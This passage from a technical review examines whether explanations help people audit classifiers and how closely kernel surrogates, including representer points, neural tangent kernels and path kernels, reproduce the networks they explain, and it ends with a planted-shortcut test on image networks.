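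On biographies, participants were 60.0% accurate alone, 64.4% with the highlights and 71.2% with the examples. The classifier was 62.5% accurate, so participants with the examples did better than either the classifier or participants alone. Unlike the examples, the highlights made participants less accurate when the classifier was wrong.

The details show where the benefit came from. The classifier was wrong in 39 of the biography judgments made with examples:

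| Classifier's predictions for the two similar biographies | Judgments | Participant gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 9 |
| One wrong | 13 | 4 |
| Both right | 16 | 6 |

In the 65 judgments where the classifier was right, it never got both examples wrong. Getting both wrong was therefore a reliable warning of an error, and most participants noticed the warning. When the classifier was wrong but had got both examples right, participants usually missed the error.

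This is a problem for the KDA's explanations, whose templates do not include whether the network labels the landmark correctly. The label check ensures that every supporting landmark the auditor sees has the predicted label, similar to the situation in which Chen and colleagues' participants did worst. Adding the network's prediction for each landmark would be easy, but a network usually labels its training examples correctly, so this might rarely give the auditor a warning. Predictions from a version of the network trained without those landmarks would be more informative.

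The study was small and exploratory. About three quarters of the participants had graduate degrees, most had often worked with machine learning, and they had to think aloud as they decided. No participants saw the prediction alone, so the comparison with unaided judgments combines the effect of the prediction with that of the examples. The comparison between examples and highlights is fairer because both included the prediction. Neither this study nor Lai and Tan's tested explanations of a deep network.

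### Whether people can predict the model

A person who understands how a model works should be able to predict its output, including its mistakes. Researchers call this simulatability. It tests understanding of the model more directly than Audit Accuracy does, because knowing the right answer is not enough to predict the model's mistakes.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five explanation methods on text and tabular data. In the forward test, people studied explained examples and then predicted the model's output on new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the output would change when the input changed. Explanations based on a prototype (a representative example) improved counterfactual predictions across the two kinds of data. On text, no method clearly improved both kinds of prediction. People's quality ratings did not appear to predict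 how much an explanation helped them in the counterfactual test. This is a reason for caution about the KDA studies, which use quality ratings as their data.

Other explanations of text classifiers have done little better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) gave people 60 film reviews, 40 with explanations, and asked them to guess a classifier's output on the other 20. They were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME explanations, 69% after seeing attention weights and 75% after seeing random explanations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could alter texts and watch the predictions and explanations change, but they predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance. Explanations did not improve their predictions even when the model was linear.

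A person who sees the explanation and knows the supporting landmark's label can read off the network's decision. So a fair test of the KDA would show people explanations for one set of questions, then ask them for predictions on another set without explanations. If they could then predict which questions the KDA gets wrong, they would have learned something about the network from the analogies.

### Whether people trust too much

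Explanations can increase confidence without improving understanding. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a study in which 28 participants predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A KDA explanation could have the same effect, although it draws analogies with training examples and GPT-4's explanations did not.

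*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured over-trust by recording people's answers before they saw the AI's suggestion and counting how often they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. With explanations written as text, people without experience of AI switched to the wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Auditors' backgrounds may therefore matter a good deal, so five annotators, at least four of them trained in language processing, are a narrow basis for predicting how the general public would react.

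Evidence that readers can check may work better. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's claims to the underlying data. Compared with no explanation, citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Readers can use the cited data to check the claim itself, whereas a KDA's landmark is only a different question with a known answer.

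People can also trust AI too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including the hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with someone's first judgment and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The researchers think the main difficulty is that people cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough. Explanations did not reliably fix this. In one study of dermatologists, advice with explanations was no more helpful than advice without them.

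### Labelling the text without seeing the network's answer

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't require explaining the AI's answers. A person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The procedure was on average 4.45 points more accurate over the 10 datasets than giving people the AI's advice. It also did better in 11 of 16 conditions in which the advice came with an explanation. The three conditions where it did worse all came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance.

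The procedure provides a benchmark for the KDA audit. With two categories and independent errors, if the network's accuracy is a and each person's is h, the accuracy of the final answers is

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

For a = 0.936 and h = 0.9, the final accuracy is 97.8%, and the second person decides 15.1% of the cases. An auditor who reads explanations and has a 90% hit rate sends the same share of cases to the second person and reaches the same final accuracy. The explanations improve the result only if they raise the auditor's hit rate above the same person's accuracy when labelling the questions unaided.

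People and networks often find the same texts difficult, so their errors are not fully independent. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Explanations could help most on such texts, if they reveal a weakness in the network's decision that a person would otherwise miss.

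## Kernels taken from the trained network itself

A KDA's explanations depend on a kernel that its developers chose before training, such as a tree kernel. To explain an existing network, an auditor needs a kernel that reflects what the network learned. Researchers have built such kernels from a network's embeddings of texts and from the gradients of its outputs, which describe how the outputs change when the parameters change slightly.

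### The last layer as a kernel machine

Most classifiers end with a linear layer. The earlier layers turn a text x into a list of numbers f(x), called the final embedding. The last layer multiplies f(x) by a weight matrix Θ to produce one score per class. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proves that, under two conditions, each score is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training examples.

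The first condition is that training includes a penalty λ‖Θ‖² on the last layer's weights, with λ above zero. The second is that training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to Θ is zero. If sᵢ stands for the scores on training example i and Lᵢ for the loss, this means

(1/n) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ) f(xᵢ)ᵀ + 2λΘ = 0

Solving for Θ and multiplying by the embedding of a new text gives

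s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)·f(x), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ

This is a kernel machine whose kernel is the dot product of two final embeddings. Without the penalty, the first equation would no longer contain Θ, so it could not be solved for Θ.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example's weight for a class is (y − p)/(2λn), where y is 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 if it does not, and p is the network's probability for that class. If 2λn = 2, a Location question with p = 0.9 for Location has a weight of 0.05, and a Number question with p = 0.3 for Location has a weight of −0.15. If their dot products with a new question are 40 and 10, they contribute 2.0 and −1.5 to its Location score. An example that the network fits perfectly has a weight of zero, however similar it is to the new text. Weights are largest in magnitude for examples that the network fits poorly,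 including those with wrong labels.

The weights are therefore useful for finding errors in training data. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of automobile and horse pictures, then checked the pictures in order of weight. They found as many wrong labels as with influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example would change if a training example counted for more. In another experiment, an image classifier mistook 12 of 181 antelopes for deer. For all 12, the same four training pictures were among those that lowered the antelope score most. All four showed antelopes but were labeled as other animals.

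Their only test on text was preliminary and used an LSTM (an older type of language network) that classified film reviews with 87.5% accuracy. They give one example, a negative review. The training review that counted most against the model's decision on it was a favourable one that described a character in unfavourable terms.

### Networks trained without the penalty

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points depend on a particular set-up and so could count as an intrinsic method, one that must be built into the model's design. For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues keep the earlier layers and fit a new last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's probabilities. This took less than a minute on an image classifier. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of probabilities was close to 1, but that is weak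 evidence of fidelity when both models are accurate.

Fitting a new layer also changes what the example weights mean. The new layer is fitted to the original network's probabilities instead of the true labels, so an example's weight is the original probability minus the new one, divided by 2λn. This weight measures how far the penalty moved the new layer's prediction from the original on that example. It can be large even if the example had little effect on the original network's training.

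The weights on the training sentences are also not unique. BERT-base's final embedding has 768 numbers, and a training set usually has thousands of sentences, so infinitely many sets of weights would produce the same last layer. As with duplicate landmarks in a KDA, we cannot tell from the network's outputs which set is right.

The method is fast enough for routine use. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, fitting the new layer took about 7 seconds, and each explanation then took 0.1 seconds. Influence functions took 267 seconds per explanation on average.

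### Comparing gradients

The final embedding contains the result of the earlier layers' computation, but not how they reached it. Suppose a small film-review classifier has two inputs, where x₁ is 1 if a review contains "excellent" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "five stars". The network computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and then the score v·h, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v = 2. Review A contains only "excellent" and review B contains only "five stars". Both give h = 1, so a kernel based on the final embedding treats them as identical.

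The eNTK compares gradients instead. The derivatives of the score with respect to v, w₁ and w₂ are h, vx₁ and vx₂, so the gradients are (1, 2, 0) for review A and (1, 0, 2) for review B. Their dot product is 1, and each has a dot product of 5 with itself. The normalised similarity is therefore 1/5 = 0.2, because the reviews use the same v but different first-layer weights.

For a network with several outputs, the eNTK has a value for every pair of outputs c and c′:

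k(x, x′) = ∇F_c(x) · ∇F_c′(x′)

The kernel value also describes how training on one text would change the model's score for another. A small training step that raises review A's score moves the parameters along the gradient of that score. If the step raises A's score by 0.05, it raises B's by 0.01, and all of B's increase comes from the change in v.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) splits a language model's eNTK into two parts. The embedding part is the dot product of the final embeddings, and the gradient part comes from the gradients of those embeddings with respect to the earlier parameters. For reviews A and B, the embedding part is 1 and the gradient part is 0. The embedding part links each output only to itself, but the gradient part can link different outputs, so training a model to produce one word after one prompt can change the score of a different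 word after another.

### Making the kernel small enough to compute

With N texts and C classes, the full eNTK is a table with NC rows and NC columns. Engel and colleagues reduce it to N rows and N columns with the trace neural tangent kernel (trNTK), which keeps only the entries that compare a class with itself and adds them up:

trNTK(x, x′) = Σ_c g_c(x)·g_c(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

Here g_c(x) is the gradient of the score for class c, and g(x) is all the class gradients joined end to end. Dividing by the lengths turns the result into a cosine similarity and prevents a few training sentences with unusually long gradients from dominating the kernel.

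The gradients for a two-class BERT-base and 9,515 training sentences contain about 2 trillion numbers, or 8 terabytes at four bytes each. Engel and colleagues shorten them by random projection, multiplying each gradient by the same matrix of random numbers, such as 1s and −1s, to produce a list of 10,240 numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections roughly preserve dot products. With 10,240 numbers, the typical error in a cosine similarity is about 1/√10,240 ≈ 0.01 or less, and the projected gradients take up less than a gigabyte.

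A cheaper alternative, the pseudo neural tangent kernel (pNTK), adds up the scores for all the classes before taking the gradient, so each text needs only one. For two classes, its numerator is

g₁·g₁′ + g₂·g₂′ + g₁·g₂′ + g₂·g₁′

The first two terms are the trNTK's numerator. The other two compare different classes, and the pNTK is a good substitute only if those two terms are small or cancel out.

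Engel and colleagues also tested two kernels that need no gradients. One uses the cosine similarity of the final embeddings, and the other combines the embeddings from many layers.

### Training the surrogate on the correct labels

All of these kernels go into the same surrogate, a kernel machine with separate weights for each class:

scores(x) = W k(x, X) + b

Here k(x, X) lists the similarities between x and every training example, W holds the weights and b the constants. For class c, the attribution of training example i includes an equal share of the constant:

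A_c(x, xᵢ) = W_ci k(x, xᵢ) + b_c/N

The surrogate learns W and b from the true labels, not from the network's outputs. Each BERT-base model labelled more than 99% of its training sentences correctly but averaged only 83.4% on new ones, so the training data contain almost none of the mistakes that the surrogate should reproduce. If the surrogate makes the same mistakes on new sentences, it must be mainly because the kernel places those sentences close to training sentences of the wrong class. Shared mistakes are therefore stronger evidence for the kernel than they would be if the surrogate had learned to imitate them.

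When Engel and colleagues fitted the surrogate to BERT-base's outputs instead of the true labels, Kendall's τ fell for all six kernels. With the trNTK, it fell from 0.81 to 0.50. They suggest that true labels work better because the network and the surrogate then solve the same optimisation problem. True labels do not always work better, however, because fitting to the outputs of ResNet18, an image classifier, raised τ for the projected pNTK from 0.41 to 0.67.

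The size of the fall on BERT-base is also puzzling. The network's labels for the training sentences were almost identical to the true ones, so swapping one set for the other should have made little difference. The fall more likely came from using the network's numerical outputs or from the way the surrogate was fitted to them. A different fitting procedure might do better.

### Why the two measures rank the kernels differently

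The BERT-base models were trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) to classify sentences from linguistics texts as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table gives averages over four models with different random seeds. The last column is estimated from the rate of shared mistakes and the models' accuracy. With two classes, the network and the surrogate give different labels exactly when only one of them is wrong.

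| Kernel | Kendall's τ | Rate of shared mistakes | Different labels, out of 1,049 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| trNTK | 0.81 | 0.67 | about 70 |
| Projected trNTK | 0.80 | 0.61 | about 85 |
| Projected pNTK | 0.72 | 0.86 | about 25 |
| Embeddings from many layers | 0.65 | 0.86 | about 25 |
| Final embedding | 0.52 | 0.91 | about 15 |
| trNTK without normalisation | 0.5 | 0.71 | about 60 |

Kendall's τ compares the order of confidence in about 550,000 pairs of sentences, and the network labels both sentences correctly in most pairs. The rate of shared mistakes depends only on the roughly 200 sentences that at least one model gets wrong. The trNTK therefore best reproduces how the network ranks sentences by confidence, while the final embedding best reproduces the network's labels.

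The structure of the network probably explains much of this. BERT's last layer is linear, so a surrogate based on the final embedding only has to learn a similar linear rule. In a well-trained classifier, the final embeddings of each class also tend to form a tight cluster, which researchers call neural collapse. Many different rules will give a whole cluster the same label, but they can rank the examples within it differently by confidence.

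Neural collapse also affects which training examples an auditor sees. Engel and colleagues found that the images most similar to a test image under the trNTK were conceptually closer to it than those selected by the final embedding. They think neural collapse had removed the differences within each class. If the collapse were complete, every Location question would be equally similar to the question about Zimbabwe. The surrogate could still reproduce all the network's labels, but the California question would explain the prediction no better than the Danube question.

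Engel and colleagues prefer the trNTK because its τ was consistently high, between 0.70 and 0.88 on eight combinations of network and dataset. The near-reversal in the rankings did not occur on ResNet18, where the trNTK and the embeddings from many layers scored similarly on τ (0.78 and 0.77) and on shared mistakes (0.75 and 0.80). An auditor would have to calculate both measures for the network being audited.

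The BERT-base figures are also less exact than they look, because another table in the same paper gives the trNTK a τ of 0.78 (standard error 0.02) instead of 0.81. The surrogate's accuracy relative to the network differs slightly between the tables too, so the results may come from separate fits.

Even when τ is high, the attributions add up to the surrogate's score, not to the network's confidence. Engel and colleagues fitted a curve, usually S-shaped, to convert that score into the network's probability. After an S-shaped conversion, a training sentence that contributed 10% of the surrogate's score no longer accounts for 10% of the network's probability.

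### Cost and the number of outputs

Computing the trNTK for BERT-base took 1,200 hours on one A100 GPU. The projected trNTK took 22 minutes and the projected pNTK 12 minutes. Engel and colleagues now think their layer-by-layer calculation of the full trNTK was inefficient, so the gap could be smaller. They recommend the projected version for networks with few outputs because its τ is almost the same.

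The computation needed for the trNTK, projected or not, grows in proportion to the number of outputs because each output needs its own gradient. The CoLA classifier has two outputs, while a generative language model has one for every token in its vocabulary, or 262,144 for Gemma-3-270M, a small model from Google. If the 22 minutes for two outputs scaled up in proportion, the projected trNTK would take about five and a half years for Gemma-3-270M, even with only one predicted token per text.

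Engel and colleagues suggest that the projected pNTK may be the only practical choice for such models, since it needs only one gradient per text however large the vocabulary is. But it uses the gradient of the sum of all the scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes that sum without changing the model's probabilities, so the sum alone gives no information about which token is most probable. The pNTK is informative only to the extent that it approximates the trNTK.

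Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used a shortcut that keeps the outputs separate. Gemma computes each of its 262,144 scores as a fixed linear combination of the 640 numbers in its final embedding, so the gradients of those 640 numbers are enough to reconstruct how the earlier parameters affect every score. The same shortcut would reduce the trNTK computation from five and a half years to about five days.

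### What a gradient kernel responds to

A gradient kernel's features are rates of change for millions of parameters, which are harder for a person to inspect than the fragments of grammar that a tree kernel uses. Lin looked for interpretable patterns in the gradient features by calculating the eNTK's leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every text in a dataset, and the leading ones capture the main ways the texts differ according to the kernel.

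She used 1,024 extracts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and calculated 25 eigenvectors for each of Gemma's 18 layers. She then checked whether any eigenvector tracked the grammar of the model's predicted next word, such as whether it was a noun. She chose the best eigenvector using half of the extracts and tested it on the other half. She compared the results with those from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation in the model's embeddings.

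The results are AUROC scores, each giving the chance that a randomly chosen extract with the feature receives a higher number than a randomly chosen extract without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Feature of the predicted word | eNTK | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Verb | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Plural | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Third person | 0.84 | 0.86 |

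The eNTK did better on 13 of the 14 features, although often by a small margin. Gradient similarity therefore reflects some grammatical properties that a person can recognise. Lin points out that the evidence is correlational, because she did not show that changing the model along these directions would change its behaviour. She also did not build a surrogate, so the results do not measure fidelity.

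Her experiments on arithmetic give another reason for caution. She trained a small network to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 29, a task for which researchers know what the network computes internally. The first 56 eigenvectors matched the features the network uses to represent the two inputs, and the next 56 matched those it uses for their sum and difference. However, the first 56 matched even before training, because the network's design and the data were enough to produce them. An auditor who finds a recognisable pattern in a gradient kernel should check whether it also appears in an untrained copy of the network.

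### Larger generative models

Researchers have since applied gradient kernels to much larger models, mostly to predict the results of fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). These kernels use gradients taken before fine-tuning, whereas Engel and colleagues' kernels use gradients from the finished network.

The approach relies on the model changing only slightly. If the parameters move from θ₀ to θ, the new output is approximately

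f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

Under this approximation, fine-tuning amounts to fitting a kernel machine with the eNTK. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) proves an upper bound on the approximation's error when training uses squared loss and penalises distance from θ₀. The bound grows with training time. A stronger penalty tightens it, up to a point, but may also stop the model from learning the task well.

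Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tested the approximation on models with 8 billion parameters. To reduce the computation, they used LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small set of added parameters, so the gradients were about 0.5% of their full size. They also summed the outputs, as the pNTK does, and projected the gradients to 8,192 dimensions.

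On a financial task, the kernel during fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the kernel at the start, but a kernel can change substantially and still have a similarity this high. For example, if the similarity of two texts fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the two-by-two kernel tables before and after would have a cosine similarity of 0.99. By Wang and colleagues' own theorem, a value of 0.99 allows an error of up to 14% of the initial kernel's size at each point in training.

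When a kernel is computed from summed outputs, the terms that compare different outputs can have a large total even if each is small. Wang and colleagues treat these terms as negligible because they found that gradients for different outputs had a similarity below 0.02. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 10 billion such terms and only 100,000 that compare an output with itself. If the terms comparing different outputs averaged 0.001 and the others averaged 1, those comparing different outputs would add up to 100 times as much. The approximation therefore requires positive and negative terms to cancel, in addition to each term being small.

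Wang and colleagues then compared a kernel machine with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. They report only each model's accuracy, which leaves a wide range of possible label agreement:

| Domain | Fine-tuned model | Kernel machine | Possible label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 77.3% | 71.6% | 49–94% |
| Legal | 52.4% | 54.5% | 7–98% |
| Psychological | 85.1% | 88.4% | 74–97% |

They take these results as evidence that a fixed kernel describes fine-tuning well, since the kernel machine reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy in each domain. That may be enough for choosing useful training data, which was their purpose, but it is not enough to explain the fine-tuned model's decisions.

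Zhang and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing outputs rather than accuracy, on models with up to 34 billion parameters. They used projected gradients as features in a logistic regression that predicts what the model would output after training on a given set of tasks. In their main tests, the approximation was within 2% of the model's output. For explaining what fine-tuning did, the error relative to the change in output matters more. If fine-tuning moved a score from 10.0 to 10.3, an error of 2% would be about 0.2, or two thirds of the change.

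## Why kernel surrogates depart from the networks they copy

Gradient kernels rely on the first-order expansion used above for fine-tuning, which assumes that a network's gradients stay the same throughout training. A single kernel describes all of training only while this assumption holds. When training changes the gradients, the kernel changes too, and a surrogate built from the kernel at any one point in training may not match the network.

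### When training changes the kernel

The small film-review classifier shows both effects. Its score for a review that contains only "excellent" is v × w₁, which is 2 when v = 2 and w₁ = 1. If training raises v to 2.1 and w₁ to 1.05, the expansion gives 2.2 and the true score is 2.205. If training moves them ten times as far, to 3 and 1.5, the expansion gives 4 and the true score is 4.5, so the error grows a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5. The larger change also lowers the normalised similarity between this review and one that contains only "five stars" from 0.2 to 0.14.

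Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel stays constant in an infinitely wide network with suitable random starting parameters. The output of such a network sums so many units that it can change while each unit barely changes. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a 2021 forum post, argues that this makes the infinite network a poor model of real ones, whose inner units come to represent things like cats or elements of grammar. A comment below the post describes a study that compared ordinary image networks with kernel machines built on the networks' starting kernels. The kernel machines were less accurate by 0.5 points on handwritten digits, 13 points on CIFAR-10-style images and 18 points on part of ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs.

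Engel and colleagues avoid some of this loss by computing their kernels after training, when the gradients reflect what the network has learned. But the final kernel describes how the outputs would respond to further training. The expansion doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum of the final kernel's similarities will reproduce outputs the network learned under a series of earlier kernels.

### Which fine-tuning tasks behave like kernel regression

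A pretrained language model already has useful features, so fine-tuning may not need to change them much. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model similar in size to BERT-base. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label, and applied three tests:

| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
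| A kernel machine with the starting kernel solves the task | At least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance |
| The first-order expansion holds | The expanded model achieves at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning |
| The features stay fixed | The average relative distance between the kernels before and after is below 2.0 |

The kernel machine consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of those passed all three tests for kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and an auditor would want stricter ones. For example, if fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, an expanded model with 75% accuracy would pass.

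With 16 examples per label, the kernel machine was 88.3% accurate on one set of film reviews, compared with 89.0% for the fine-tuned model. On sorting questions into six types, the kind of task the KDA handled, the kernel machine was only 56.0% accurate, compared with 80.3% for the fine-tuned model. With 64 examples per label, accuracy on the questions was 77.8% for the kernel machine and 93.2% for the fine-tuned model.

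Prompts explain part of the difference. Malladi and colleagues added text such as "It was" and a blank to each film review and had the model choose between "great" and "terrible", whereas fine-tuning usually adds a new classification layer. The prompted task resembles the gap-filling used in pretraining, so the model starts closer to a solution and fine-tuning has to change it less. On some tasks, the gap between the kernel machine and the fine-tuned model was at most 3 points with a prompt but as large as 16 without one. For classifying questions by type, the prompt was only a colon, which Malladi and colleagues think gave the model too little information about the task.

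A theorem by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fits this explanation. Their upper bound on how far the parameters move is proportional to the model's error before fine-tuning.

Malladi and colleagues treat a match in performance between the kernel machine and the fine-tuned network as necessary but not sufficient for kernel behaviour. In news classification, for example, the kernel machine solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam, the most common training algorithm for language models, did not show kernel behaviour. The learning rate that gave the best results was probably too large for the expansion to hold.

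Networks trained with Adam also need a different kernel. Adam rescales each parameter's updates, so early in training the sign of a gradient entry matters much more than its size. Malladi and colleagues therefore compare one text's gradient with the signs of the other's. This comparison is not symmetric in general, so it is not strictly a kernel. Suppose two texts have gradients (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.07. With signs, each text scores 3.1 against the other and 3.1 against itself, so training on either would have the same effect on the first text. A surrogate built on the ordinary eNTK may therefore misidentify which examples influenced a network trained with Adam.

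### Larger models and low-rank fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues also prove that LoRA approximately preserves the kernel if it adds enough parameters, because its gradients are random projections of the gradients from full fine-tuning. This result explains LoRA's success only on tasks where full fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression.

Wang and colleagues compared kernels before and during LoRA fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which ignores changes in a kernel's overall size. These changes are fairly harmless, and less damaging than changes in direction, because doubling every kernel value has the same effect as training twice as fast.

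Theory has also moved closer to current models. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives a proof that the kernel stays stable when training starts from a pretrained transformer of the kind used to generate text, if the network is wide enough. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) assumes the first-order expansion and designs a fine-tuning method from it. An approximate assumption is less of a problem for a training method than for an explanation, so an auditor would still need to compare the expanded model's outputs with the fine-tuned model's on the texts in question.

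### Adding up the kernel over training

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) lets the kernel change during training and adds up its effects. Let K_t(x, xₙ) be the dot product, at time t, of the network's gradients at a text x and at a training example xₙ, and let ℓ′ₙ(t) be the rate at which the loss on xₙ changes with the network's output.

The output on x changes at a rate equal to its gradient times the movement of the parameters. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the average loss gradient, and each example's loss gradient is ℓ′ₙ(t) times the output gradient at xₙ. Combining these facts gives

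df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σₙ ℓ′ₙ(t) K_t(x, xₙ)

and adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ ℓ′ₙ(t) K_t(x, xₙ) dt

The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) proves a version for steps of finite size, with an error on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. A thousand steps of 0.01 and ten thousand steps of 0.001 give the same length of training, but the sums of squares are 0.1 and 0.01, respectively.

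To give the formula the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of K_t over training. Each example's weight is then an average of −ℓ′ₙ(t)/N that counts the moments when K_t(x, xₙ) was large more heavily. The weight therefore depends on x, the text that the auditor wants to explain. Suppose the size of ℓ′ₙ is 0.8 early in training and 0.1 late, and compare two texts with the same training example, leaving out the sign and the factor 1/N:

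| | Early similarity | Late similarity | Path kernel | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.275 |
| Text 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.625 |

Both texts are equally similar to the example under the path kernel, but the example counts more than twice as much for text 2. Domingos acknowledges that the weights depend on the input, and Courtois and colleagues call this dependence "difficult to interpret". In an ordinary kernel machine, an auditor can check an example's general weight and its similarity to the text, but here the example has no general weight. The contributions of 1.1 and 2.5 are still valid, so an explanation could report them without splitting them into weight and similarity.

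The constant also depends on the input, because it is the network's output before training. For a fine-tuned language model, that is the pretrained model's output. If the pretrained model gave Location a score of 3.0 and fine-tuning raised it to 3.5, the fine-tuning examples would account for only the 0.5 increase.

Courtois and colleagues found that the kernel helped them understand small networks that solved simple problems perfectly. When they trained a network to recognise which parts of a flat shape were connected, the network had limited ability to handle unfamiliar shapes, and the kernel was of limited use for interpreting it.

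### An exact formula and its costs

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove the error from finite steps. For each training step s, they compare a training example's gradient at the start of the step with the new text's gradient averaged over the step:

f(x) = b + Σₛ Σᵢ aᵢₛ K(x, xᵢ, s)

The weight aᵢₛ depends on the example and the step but not on x. The constant b is the same for every input only if the network's initial output is too. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting the last layer to zero. A new classification layer could also be set up this way, but a prompted language model's initial output varies with the input.

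This formula describes one kernel machine per training step. Merging them into a single kernel machine requires each example's weight to stay constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues argue that cross-entropy meets this condition, although the weights y − p in representer points shrink as the network learns. They treat the log-probability as the network's output, so the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, and its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. The training error is then part of the kernel's gradients instead of the weight. As the probability of the correct class rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in a two-class network, the factor 1 − p in those gradients falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The kernel also treats a text differently depending on whether it is a training example or a new input.

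Bell and colleagues reproduced the outputs of a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial points in three classes, to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, one gradient per training step for each new image was not enough to get a close match, so they used 200.

Scaling this up would take a lot of storage and computation. The BERT-base gradients that would take up 8 terabytes come from the finished network alone, and the exact formula requires a similar set for every training step. With 1,000 steps and 200 gradients per step, explaining one new text would also require 200,000 gradients for that text for each output.

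Even an exact formula does not give unique attributions. Suppose a network's score is v × w, and one training step moves both parameters from 1 to 2, so the score rises from 1 to 4. Training example A causes all of the change in v, and example B causes all of the change in w. Averaging the gradient along a straight line between the two states gives each example 1.5 points. Bell and colleagues note that changing the parameters one at a time is equally valid. If v changes first, A receives 1 point and B receives 2. Both calculations reproduce the network exactly, but only the second attributes more of the increase to B than to A.

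*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's theorem to Adam and other algorithms that train on random batches. For Adam, the kernel weights each gradient direction by an amount that changes during training. The formula describes the network's output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. An auditor has one particular network, whose output for a difficult text may be far from that average. The proof also excludes networks that use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero.

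### A planted shortcut

Ordinary test data may not reveal where a surrogate differs from the network it copies. Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to some training images and gave all of those images the same false label. They then compared the network with six surrogates on ordinary test images and on copies with the square added.

| Kernel | τ, ordinary images | τ, images with the square | Accuracy difference, ordinary images | Accuracy difference, images with the square |
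|---|---|---|---|---|
| trNTK | 0.64 | 0.57 | +0.5 points | +0.1 points |
| Projected trNTK | 0.57 | 0.42 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Projected pNTK | 0.55 | 0.67 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| trNTK without normalisation | 0.34 | 0.13 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Embeddings from many layers | 0.43 | 0.26 | −2.7 | −14.0 |
| Final embedding | 0.55 | 0.45 | −3.5 | −81.3 |

On the altered images, the final-embedding surrogate's accuracy was 81 points below the network's. The network must therefore have scored at least 81%, so "accuracy" here must mean the share of images given the planted label. The network had learned the shortcut, but the surrogate gave the planted label to fewer than one image in five. On ordinary images, the surrogate's τ was about the same as the projected pNTK's, and its accuracy was only 3.5 points below the network's.

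The final embedding probably contained the necessary information. A network's last layer is usually linear, and if this one was, it produced the planted label by applying a linear rule to that embedding. The surrogate more likely departed from the network because of how the embeddings were normalised or how the surrogate's weights were fitted.

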